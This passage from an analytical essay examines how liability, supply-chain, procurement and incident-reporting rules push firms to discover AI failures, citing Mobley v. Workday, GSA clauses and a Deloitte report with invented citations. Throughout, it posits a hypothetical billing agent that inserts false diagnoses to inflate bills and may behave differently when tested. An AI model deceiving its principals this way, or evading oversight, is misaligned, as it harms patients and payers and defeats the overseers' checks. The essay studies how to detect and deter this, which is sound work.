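Questions on an insurance application can discourage a company from asking what AI its contractors use. Suppose an insurer asks whether a hospital knows of any AI in its billing. A director who has never asked the contractor can truthfully answer no, while one who has asked may have to answer yes and face a higher premium or an exclusion. If the hospital lies, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy.

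In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 removes much of this advantage for businesses. A business buying insurance must disclose what it knows and what a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. That search can include information held by other people. A British hospital could not simply rely on its managers' ignorance, although it could still argue that questioning a contractor's software vendor goes beyond a reasonable search. American rules differ by state and often depend more on what the insurer asked.

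### Reaching past the employer to the vendor

A court can also hold the company that supplies the AI responsible. The leading example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California about software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

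In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's first theory, ruling that he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants' Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' *agent*, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Lin let that claim proceed in July 2024, reasoning that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview. The order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), decided only that the allegations were enough for the case to continue. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

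In June 2026 Lin went further under California law, ruling that Workday can be liable even if its customers are not (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). A vendor is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, so a vendor in a deployment chain could not defend itself by pointing out that the buyer had done nothing wrong.

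Workday told the court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

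Workday's latest arguments show how hard it is to sue over a system that applicants can't see. It contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. Of about 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, only 112 had switched on one of the disputed features. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from employers with and without the features, so they couldn't tell which employers had them on. HR Dive reported in 2025 that the court had to order Workday to hand over a list of customers that had enabled its AI features.

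Legal privilege can protect a vendor's tests as well as an employer's. In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The ruling makes testing safer for a vendor, but it also lets the vendor withhold the results from employers that use its software.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses an economic model to compare holding AI vendors liable with holding the businesses that use their products liable. In the model, a professional uses an AI system's advice to decide whether to do something risky, and can pay to check the advice, though the check doesn't always catch an error. The professional has the right incentive to check when they are liable for any harm, but less reason to check when they can shift liability to the developer. However, users can't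 see how much a developer has spent on accuracy, and in the model only the threat of liability makes the developer spend anything.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can be better only if it leads the user to check. A hospital with no right to examine its contractor's agent can't check much, which is an argument for holding the vendor liable. That argument is weaker if the hospital could have demanded the right and chose not to. Their model also has only two parties, whereas the hospital is two contracts away from the vendor and may not know there is any advice to check.

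### Two laws on suppliers' suppliers

Other laws already deal with companies that don't know what happens deep in their supply chains. Germany and the United States have handled that ignorance in nearly opposite ways.

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023 and now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. At least once a year, they must look for human rights abuses and certain environmental harms in their own operations and at their direct suppliers. For indirect suppliers, section 9 requires a company to act only when it has *substantiated knowledge*, meaning actual indications that a violation is possible. The company must then analyze the risk and plan how to prevent or end the violation.

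The duty starts when a company has this knowledge, but the Act makes it harder to stay ignorant. Companies must run a complaints procedure open to people affected by indirect suppliers, so a worker three contracts away can give a company the knowledge that starts its duty. Credible public reports about a supplier or region can also provide that knowledge. If a company sets up a sham intermediary to turn a direct supplier into an indirect one, the law still treats the supplier as direct.

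The German government is scaling the law back. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the companies' annual reports and keep fines only for serious violations, but leave the duties in place. The government plans to replace the Act with a law implementing the European Union's supply chain directive. The EU has since limited that directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual sales, and it will not apply until 2029.

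The American law makes ignorance much less useful to importers. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, were made with forced labor. To bring the goods into the country, the importer must either rebut that presumption with clear and convincing evidence or show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company, which usually means tracing every input back to its origin. What the importer knew makes no difference, so one that can't show where its cotton came from may lose the shipment.

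### How companies responded

The evidence on Germany mostly covers what companies planned and what regulators saw. In a survey by the German Economic Institute before the Act took effect, nearly a fifth of companies said they would buy only from countries with good human rights standards, and about one in eight planned to leave countries with weak institutions, which may avoid a risk without helping anyone there. Many companies also sent their suppliers sweeping declarations to sign. The German regulator responded with guidance that companies can't simply pass their duties on and that a supplier's blanket assurance is not enough. Companies evidently found it easier to collect declarations than to investigate, though this doesn't show how many would have investigated under a stricter rule.

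By the summer of 2025, American customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth over $3.5 billion, and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them. Much of this, by value, came through Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand rather than directly from China, so the law reached suppliers several steps back in the supply chain. Importers began to demand purchase records and production documents that few had collected before.

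Those figures measure enforcement, not forced labor. In *Over-Exposed*, Crawford and Murphy (2023) of Sheffield Hallam University found that some large solar manufacturers had created separate supply chains, using cleaner materials in products for the American market while products for other countries were exposed to Xinjiang. They also found that solar companies were publishing less about their sources. A presumption can therefore lead importers to learn more about their supply chains while outsiders learn less, and it may shift products exposed to forced labor to countries whose governments don't ask about sourcing.

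### The same designs in hospital billing

Under a German-style law, the hospital group would have to examine its billing contractor every year. That is more than the privacy rules require, and a serious examination would probably reveal that the contractor uses an AI agent. But the vendor and the model developer would be indirect suppliers, so the hospital group would not have to examine them until it had some sign of a problem.

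| The hospital's position | German-style trigger | American-style presumption |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings, and no questions about the vendor | No duty to examine the vendor | Medicare refuses AI-drafted claims until the hospital proves them sound |
| Two clerks report invented diagnoses | The hospital must analyze the risk and act on it | The reports make the proof harder |
| The contractor won't say what software it uses | The hospital must deal with the contractor, but may not have to go further | The hospital can't prove its claims and isn't paid |

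The German approach works best when people know they have been harmed. A worker who hasn't been paid can complain, and a journalist can report it. Patients may never see the invented diagnoses, so the complaints procedure might go unused while the agent keeps adding them. If a rule applies only after a warning, misaligned behavior may continue for a very long time.

The American approach doesn't require a warning. Medicare could presume that claims drafted by certain AI systems were unreliable until hospitals showed that the diagnoses matched the doctors' notes. A hospital would then have to ask its contractor about AI, and the contractor would have to ask the vendor, because all of them would lose money without an answer. The evidence would be easier to produce than proof of how workers lived in a distant factory, since an independent coder could compare a random sample of claims with the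 notes.

The rule would be harsh, though. Medicare handles more than a billion claims a year, and a small hospital could run out of money while it waited for payment. Somebody would have to decide which systems to list and find the ones that contractors failed to mention. Hospitals might also copy the solar manufacturers by using a carefully tested agent for Medicare and a cheaper one for private insurers. Under a milder version, payments could continue, and only hospitals whose bills rose unusually fast would have to provide the sample. This would catch an agent that inflated bills quickly but could miss one that did so slowly.

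## Do procurement clauses on AI make buyers and contractors find out?

A large buyer can write questions about AI into its contracts without waiting for a court or regulator. Governments are the largest buyers, and an Australian case shows how much a department can miss even after discussing AI with its contractor.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the automated system it uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss appointments and other obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and alerted journalists. On August 22 the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about two books and two articles in the footnotes.

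Deloitte (2025) gave its account in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, which later released it under freedom of information law. The consultants had used AI at two stages. Early on, they proposed using a tool based on ChatGPT to analyze the system's computer code. The proposal covered the risks, and the employment department consented after considering it. The tool ran on the department's own cloud account.

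Just before delivering the report, the team used AI again, this time having ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house Deloitte tool, shorten a summary of a court case and "complete and format" the citations. A language model asked to complete a citation may make up whatever is missing. The letter describes the department's consent to the code analysis but mentions no consent to this second use. Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources. The team corrected some errors, but Deloitte found more when it reviewed the report again in August.

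The public report did not disclose the use of AI until the department published a corrected version in October. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte had removed a quotation wrongly attributed to a judge and would repay the last installment of a contract worth about A$440,000.

Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone was trying not to know. The false citations look like ordinary carelessness, and they came to light because the report was public and one of its readers knew the literature. If the department had not published the report, they might still be there.

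The contract did little to reveal the problem sooner. The letter cites no term that required Deloitte to declare its use of AI. The contract did have a clause on "significant events," and the finance department asked whether the errors counted as one. Deloitte replied that the errors did not and could not have a material adverse effect on the matters listed in the clause. Deloitte was therefore judging the seriousness of its own mistake, and only after a newspaper had found it.

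Australia already had model contract clauses for suppliers that use AI, but agencies could choose whether to include them. In November 2025 the government published a plan for AI in the public service that included setting clearer expectations for outside providers. If a firm rule had required suppliers to declare AI use, the department would have learned about the second stage, but somebody would still have had to look up the footnotes.

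### Three versions of an American clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs standing contracts through which much of the federal government buys goods and services. During 2026 it wrote an AI clause for those contracts and weakened several of the clause's requirements while writing it.

GSA published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It was meant for contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it. It also made them responsible for whether the companies supplying those systems followed the clause, including companies that had no contract with the government.

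GSA published a second draft on June 17. It covered only large language models that process government data. It exempted models embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor, and models whose function was "incidental" to what the government was buying. Contractors still had to list their models, but if the contract set no deadline, they had 120 days from the start of work to do so.

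The final version of the GSA clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it applies only when the government is buying AI. It doesn't cover AI tools that contractors use internally and the government neither receives nor accesses, unless the official in charge of the contract decides otherwise. GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a policy that remains in force until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

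| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Every AI system used in the work, in contracts for AI | Language models that process government data, with exemptions for embedded and incidental uses | Language models that the government is buying and that handle its data |
| Checking suppliers | Contractor is responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence," which flow-down clauses or attestations can satisfy | "Best efforts" at due diligence, shown by flow-down clauses, attestations and records |
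| Reporting violations | No general duty | Within 72 hours, for any "known non-adherence" | Within 72 hours, for a material violation |
| Reporting a change that makes the model less safe or accurate | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days |

Published accounts of the final clause leave it unclear whether contractors must still list their models. This matters less than it would have in March, because any list the clause required would omit the tools contractors use internally.

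Deloitte's second use of AI would almost certainly fall outside the final clause, because the Australian government was buying a report and never used MyAssist. The June draft would probably have exempted it too, because formatting footnotes is such an incidental use. Even the March draft might not have applied, because the contract was for a review, not for AI.

The clause could also miss the billing agent. Suppose a federal hospital bought its billing through a GSA contract. The contractor's agent would read government patient records every day, but the hospital would receive only finished claims and would never log in to the agent. The contractor could argue that the agent was an internal tool. The official in charge could close that gap by extending the clause to any AI the contractor uses, but would have to think of doing so, probably without knowing that the agent existed.

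### Does anyone have to look?

The June draft required contractors to take care in "selecting and overseeing" the companies behind a model, as quoted in the *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group of government contractors. Contractors could comply without investigating those companies themselves. They could pass the requirements on in a flow-down clause, or get an attestation from someone with authority at each company, even if that company had tested nothing.

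The final clause is a little better on this point. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors show compliance through flow-down clauses, attestations and "documented due diligence efforts." A contractor with a record of its efforts has probably at least asked some questions. But "best efforts" lets a contractor argue that a vendor refused to answer and that it could do nothing more. The False Claims Act adds pressure mainly on a contractor that already suspects an attestation is false.

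The June draft's 72-hour rule applied only to "known" failures to follow the clause. The Wiley alert describes the final rule as requiring notice within 72 hours of a material violation, without the word "known." If the deadline runs from the violation itself, a contractor that never checks could miss it without realizing, which would be a reason to check. In practice, though, an official may find it hard to penalize a contractor for not reporting a violation it hadn't discovered. The word "material" also lets the contractor be the first to judge what is serious enough to report, as Deloitte did.

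Reporting a fault is also risky for the contractor because it gives the government a reason to suspend use of the model. The final clause allows suspension at any time, whereas the June draft allowed it only until the contractor fixed the problem.

The seven-day rule covers changes that make a model more biased, less truthful or less restrained. In the drafts, the deadline ran from the day the contractor identified the change. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reads the final clause the same way and points out that it gives no advance warning. The rule also applies only to changes, so if the billing agent has added false diagnoses since the vendor installed it, there is nothing to report.

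Both drafts did require contractors to look for failures in one way, by regularly evaluating the system's outputs against verified facts. But this duty expressly excluded "Data Outputs," which the drafts defined as what the system generates in performing the contract. A contractor would have had to test the billing agent on other material and could have ignored the claims it was drafting. Such testing would catch a generally unreliable model but would be much less likely to catch one that misbehaves only when real money depends on the answer.

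The documentation rules had a similar weakness. Contractors had to hand over "existing commercial documentation" on request, including on known biases and limitations. A vendor that hadn't looked for biases or limitations could truthfully report none, as it could under a warranty given "to the best of our knowledge." The government could still decide that the documents it received were not enough to show compliance, but it would have to notice what was missing.

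For AI agents, the final clause requires a summary of the steps the system took, the models it used and the sources it consulted. Zava reports that this requirement applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. A vendor could keep the summary short by recording little, although the clause also expects contractors to try to build required features that don't exist yet. The summary could help a hospital by showing that the agent never opened a patient's notes before adding a diagnosis, but it might show nothing odd if the agent read the notes and then ignored them.

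### A right to test

The most promising term gives the government the right to test the model itself. The March draft let it run its own automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users," and the final clause keeps the right to test. Testing the deployed system matters because a vendor's demonstration may use a different model or settings from those the customer gets. The March draft also let the government keep its tests secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass them.

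A federal hospital with this right could give the agent a thousand invented patient notes that an independent coder had already coded correctly. If the agent's mistakes nearly always raised the bill, the hospital would have good evidence of a problem without seeing the vendor's trade secrets. The hospital would have to make the notes realistic enough that the agent treated them like ordinary work.

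But the testing term doesn't require an agency to run tests, and an agency with no test cases, or nobody to write them, gains nothing from the right. Such an agency also gains nothing from the period for comparing an old model with its replacement. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to provide at least 30 days to compare a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Zava advises buyers to have their own tests ready before they negotiate for access. If another company owns the model and decides to retire it, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and try to get the buyer access to the successor.

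Agencies might also prefer not to test. A bad result could force an official to suspend a system that colleagues rely on, or to explain why the agency bought it. But an agency with the right to test can no longer excuse not testing by blaming the vendor for keeping the system closed.

### Who can see the outputs under "eyes off" rules?

*Eyes off* rules limit which people can read a customer's data while an AI system processes it. The government has good reasons to want them, because its prompts and documents may contain medical records, tax returns or unannounced plans, and each additional reader could leak them or use them for another purpose.

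The March draft allowed people at the contractor or the AI company to review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. It required that each review be logged and justified, and that the government have access to the log. The stricter June draft called for systems that process data and produce answers "without human content review," and for technical controls that stop staff from viewing the data during normal operations. Logs had to track the processing without recording the data itself.

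Under the June wording, an engineer at the software vendor might see that the agent read a note at 10:42 and drafted a claim a few seconds later. The engineer may know better than anyone what a badly trained agent looks like, but could not read the note or the claim, and so could not notice that the claim contained a diagnosis missing from the note. The hospital's staff could read both documents, but they might have no reason to compare them and little idea of what to look for.

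The rule would also give the vendor a strong excuse for not looking. Companies usually have to explain why they didn't look, but this vendor could say that its contract prohibited it from doing so.

The Coalition complained that the June draft contradicted itself, because consultants have to read an AI system's output to do the work the government hired them for. It asked GSA to apply the restriction only to technical staff behind the scenes, and to say whether people could still review data for safety and quality. Both requests are reasonable. The first would have protected consultants reading their own drafts, but only the second would have helped the vendor's engineer.

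GSA seems to have moved some way toward them. Will reports that the final clause lets companies that provide services such as hosting, technical support, security and maintenance access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. According to Zava, the records that contractors must make available also cover access by human reviewers, which would make little sense if the clause banned human review. But the clause only permits review and doesn't require it, so a cautious vendor may decide that checking a sample of claims for false diagnoses is not "necessary."

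The drafts also restricted how a company could act on a fault it had found. If feedback contained confidential government data, the contractor could use it only to perform that contract, not to improve the system in general. The Coalition warned that this would stop companies from fixing defects they discovered through government work. That overstates the problem, because a vendor could often describe a defect without including government data. Doing so may be harder with misaligned behavior, where the evidence can be a pattern across thousands of real claims.

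A buyer can have both confidentiality and inspection if it is willing to pay for them. Each month, the hospital could let a few named reviewers read a random sample of notes and claims on its premises, and log what they open. The March draft's rule of logged and justified access is closer to this arrangement than the June draft's near-total ban. But the March draft allowed access only when the system needed it to run or after an incident, so it would not permit a routine search for faults.

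### What contractors objected to

Many of the objections came from companies in the middle of the chain, which use models built by others. The Coalition argued that these companies cannot see how a model works and cannot make its developer tell them. It said that major developers sell access on standard terms and don't sign attestations for each customer's contracts. If that is right, most contractors could not use either of the two ways to comply in the June draft.

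The Coalition wanted contractors to be able to rely on documents that developers already publish, such as security certifications, and asked for a safe harbor for contractors whose developers refuse to cooperate. Both changes would make the clause easier to comply with, but a security certification provides little evidence about whether an agent invents diagnoses, and the safe harbor would give contractors a reason to accept a developer's refusal.

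It also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of the developers it had accepted. This seems better, because one buyer with the federal government's purchasing power is more likely to get answers than hundreds of contractors asking separately, and the government would pay for the questions only once. But the list would not show what a vendor later did to a model, and in the hospital example the vendor's training caused the problem.

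Cost was a common complaint. The Coalition objected to listing every model "made available" to staff, which in a large company could include many tools that nobody used for government work. It also said that logging every use of an AI assistant by every employee would be unworkable. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, asked GSA to phase the clause in and reduce the burden of compliance (PSC (2026) summarizes its comments). These objections have some force, since a list of 200 models could be no more useful than no list for finding the one that matters.

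Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. The Coalition still worried about requests for a model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters," which it said only the developer would have. The government's right to run its own tests avoids much of this dispute, because a tester can observe what the system does without knowing how it works.

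The flow-down rules caused trouble for developers that publish their models for anyone to download. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June requirements reached developers that might have no part in the government's contract. A developer may not know that a contractor has downloaded its model, so it can hardly agree to contract terms. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to exclude developers that don't host the service themselves. Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

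GSA largely accepted that argument. The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, and a GSA spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicate work and make the clause more commercially practical. Contractors must still pass on the rules about foreign control for models whose weights alone are public, but not for fully open models, whose code and training data are public too.

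Tying duties to the data is a sensible way to protect confidentiality, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but it works less well for finding faults. A developer that publishes a model with a tendency to deceive may never handle government records, and the clause would then give nobody in the chain a duty to ask what the developer's own tests had found.

Reactions to the final version were mostly favorable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a significant improvement" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Much of the relief was about a different issue, the removal of most of the language about political bias. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several terms that could keep technology companies out of government work.

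### Asking at the bidding stage

Britain relies on a simpler method, which is to suggest questions that government buyers can ask bidders. The questions are in a procurement note on AI that the Cabinet Office issued in March 2024 and reissued in 2025 as PPN 017. One is whether the bidder used AI to write its bid, and another is whether its service will include AI. The note doesn't ban AI-written bids, and buyers are not supposed to score the answer to the first question.

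Because that answer is left out of the score, a bidder loses no points by admitting that it used AI and has less reason to hide it. The note also suggests that buyers follow up where appropriate, for example with further questions, presentations or site visits. This prompts buyers to investigate more directly than most of the GSA clause does. But it is only guidance, and a busy department can file the answers without reading them.

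The question about the service is more useful for a deployment chain. A British hospital that asked a billing company this question would at least prompt the company to find out what its software vendor had installed. The subject may never come up under the American clause if the contractor uses the AI only within its own business.

But a bidder can only describe its plans. Deloitte's team turned to AI for the citations at the end of a review that had begun more than six months earlier, so an honest bid might not have mentioned it. To catch such a late addition, the buyer would have to ask again when the work arrived and check some of it.

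## What must a firm know before it has to report an incident?

A contract can require a supplier to describe its AI before the work starts. If the AI later fails, incident-reporting laws determine whether anyone has to tell a regulator or the people it harmed. Under nearly all of these laws, the duty to report depends in some way on what the firm knows, and the wording of that condition can determine whether a firm that never looked for failures has broken the law.

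Five older laws use different wording. The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law, and the SEC regulates American securities markets.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who reports | Must anyone look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Becoming "aware" of a data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | The organization in charge of the data; its contractors must tell it | Yes, but under separate security duties |
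| SEC cyber rule | Deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days | The listed company | No, but it must judge materiality without unreasonable delay after discovering an incident |
| US health breach rule | The first day someone knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 days | Hospitals and insurers tell patients; contractors tell the hospital or insurer | In effect, yes |
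| US consumer product rule | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Yes, once a complaint or other warning arrives |
| US vehicle safety law | Learning of a defect and deciding in good faith that it affects safety | Five working days | The manufacturer | Not expressly |

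### When the clock starts

Suppose the billing agent sends 3,000 patients' records to the wrong insurer. A technician at the software vendor notices something odd in the logs that day but doesn't follow it up.

If the hospital were in the EU, its 72-hour reporting period would probably not have started. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) define awareness as a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An organization may investigate briefly before it counts as aware. Under the guidelines, a hospital becomes aware of a contractor's breach once the contractor tells it. The contractor must tell the hospital without undue delay, but only after becoming aware itself, so one technician's lack of curiosity can delay reporting by everyone further along the chain.

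It is also unclear whose awareness counts inside a company. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, told the board that employees at some companies deliberately delay informing senior managers, in the mistaken belief that this keeps the 72 hours from starting. This is one person's account, without figures, but a deadline that depends on awareness would be expected to encourage such delays.

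The SEC's rule, adopted in 2023, starts the reporting period even later. A listed hospital company could know all about the leak and not have to disclose it until it decides that the leak would matter to investors. The rule covers incidents on suppliers' systems, but the SEC said when adopting it that companies generally need not make inquiries outside their regular channels of communication with those suppliers. A company whose contracts set up few such channels will therefore have less to disclose.

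The American health rule is the strictest of the three. Under the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), a breach counts as discovered on the first day that any of the firm's staff or agents knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The vendor's time to report may therefore have started when the technician saw the log entry. The rule also gives firms a reason to investigate, because it presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the firm can show a low probability that the data was compromised.

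Even so, if the vendor, the contractor and the hospital are independent of one another, each may have up to 60 days to pass on the news, so patients could wait 180 days to hear it, although each firm must also avoid unreasonable delay. If the contractor is legally the hospital's agent, the contractor's knowledge counts as the hospital's from the start. The hospital therefore has more protection if the contractor stays independent, as it does with liability for the contractor's work.

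The rules of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) are the most specific about what a company should have found out. A complaint counts as received once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its importance. The commission ordinarily allows up to 5 working days for the complaint to reach the responsible executive, and up to 10 for an investigation unless the company can justify more. After that, it treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, even if the company never investigated. The company then has 24 hours to report. It should report if in doubt, though it may still deny that the product is dangerous.

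Billing software isn't a consumer product, but if a similar rule covered it, a period of about three weeks would have started when the clerks showed the director the invented diagnoses. By the end of that period, the hospital would count as knowing what a proper check of the file would have revealed, even if the director refused to open it.

### How General Motors knew and didn't know

In February 2014, General Motors told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that the ignition switches in some of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position. The engine would then lose power, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to almost 2.2 million US vehicles. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

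GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. In his summary of the findings for the Senate, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) described a company in which different people had different parts of the answer for about a decade.

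One engineer had approved an ignition switch that turned far more easily than GM's specification allowed. The employees who later investigated crashes did not learn this until 2013. In 2004 and 2005, other engineers knew that cars were stalling on the road, but they didn't consider this a safety problem because they didn't realize that the same turn of the key that stalled the cars also disabled the airbags. Several committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

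*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005. The notice explained the fault and suggested that customers take nonessential items off their key chains. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) reports that sales of the compact cars topped 200,000 in 2005 and in each of the next two years.

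In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number. Crash investigators saw that accidents changed sharply with the 2008 models, but as far as they could tell, the switch was the same in every year. The engineer later told them he had never changed it.

People outside GM linked the switch to the airbags before the company did, as early as 2007 according to Valukas. A state trooper's report on a fatal crash in Wisconsin made the connection. In 2009, according to Friedman's *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014), a supplier sent GM a report and a diagram showing that the Cobalt's airbags would not work unless the key was in the run position. By 2011 GM's own outside lawyers were warning that it might have to pay punitive damages for doing nothing. GM's staff did not understand that the part had changed until 2013, when an expert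 working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them. The recall took another ten months.

Much of this fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The engineers who knew about the stalls did not understand the airbags, while the investigators studying the airbags did not know about the new switch. One engineer's concealment made the confusion much worse, but most of the others don't seem to have been avoiding the answer.

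GM had also taught its staff to write in a way that made warnings easier to miss. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation that advised employees to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect." Companies have an ordinary reason to give such advice, since a careless phrase in an email can lose them a lawsuit. But the vehicle safety law applies to defects, and an engineer told to avoid the word will find it harder to warn a manager about one. Friedman, who was then running NHTSA, criticized the training for this reason.

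By 2012 the delay was due to concealment rather than ignorance. According to the Department of Justice, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew by that spring that the switch could stop airbags from inflating. They kept the investigation "offline," outside the normal recall process, and GM did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and agreed to pay $900 million in return for a deferred prosecution.

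The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, thinks Valukas was too lenient with the company. It called his report a corporate defense against criminal charges and accused him of leaving out evidence that top managers had regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. If the accusation is right, less of the early delay was innocent. Valukas left questions of criminal responsibility to the government and the courts.

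### What the vehicle law rewarded

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2014 settlement over GM's late report, sets out the rule that GM broke. A manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. A company that has not yet determined this can therefore argue that its five days have not begun. GM's recall committee met on December 17, 2013, did not agree to report, and did not meet again until January 31.

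Under the settlement, GM may no longer delay a recall meeting because it has not found the precise cause of a defect or a way to fix it. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering, so it had to report suspicions as well as conclusions. In a later order, NHTSA described the general deadline as five working days after a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of a defect, wording much closer to constructive knowledge.

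Under the consumer product rule, GM might have had about ten working days to investigate, starting in 2007, when it began to notice that airbags were failing to inflate. It already had information in its own databases that could have connected the airbags to the switch. A reasonable team might not have made the connection in that time, given the misleading part number, but GM would have had much less to gain from letting the investigation drag on.

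The fine for reporting late was $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. That is about $16 per recalled vehicle. Without the cap, a penalty of $7,000 per vehicle would have exceeded $15 billion.

### Investigations without reports

GM's managers kept an investigation out of the normal process. In cybersecurity, lawyers have developed a more routine way to limit the record an investigation leaves. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what happens when lawyers take charge after a data breach.

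If a lawyer hires the technical investigators, attorney-client privilege may protect their findings, and so may a related rule for documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. Lawyers now often manage the whole response to a breach. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

The researchers conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They did not record the interviews, because early conversations suggested that people would refuse to take part if recorded. At least two of the three researchers attended every interview, and one took notes. They later sent all participants a summary to check. They also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

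None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups." Many lawyers blamed recent court decisions, especially *In re Capital One* (2020), in which a court ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his cases had produced a written report before that decision, and that at most a quarter did now.

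Lawyers took other precautions besides leaving the report unwritten. They often told investigators not to recommend security improvements to the client, and kept the findings from most of the client's staff. Some preferred to hire investigators who did not already know the client's network. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers, regulators and the police any written account of the breach.

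The lawyers' choices affect which failures leave a record. Several said they were less likely to request a report when a company's security had been very poor, and more likely when the breach had happened despite good security. The existing reports therefore give too favorable a picture of how companies fail.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are across the industry. They recruited many of the lawyers from firms on insurers' approved lists, and these lawyers were the most likely to discourage reports. They did not interview in-house general counsel. Still, the interviews are useful evidence because so many lawyers described the practice openly, and the investigators who lost report-writing work gave a similar account.

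These companies were avoiding a clear explanation of the breach's cause, not knowledge of the breach itself, which they usually could not have missed. State breach laws require only limited information, so a company can meet its deadline and tell its customers what data it lost without recording why the breach happened.

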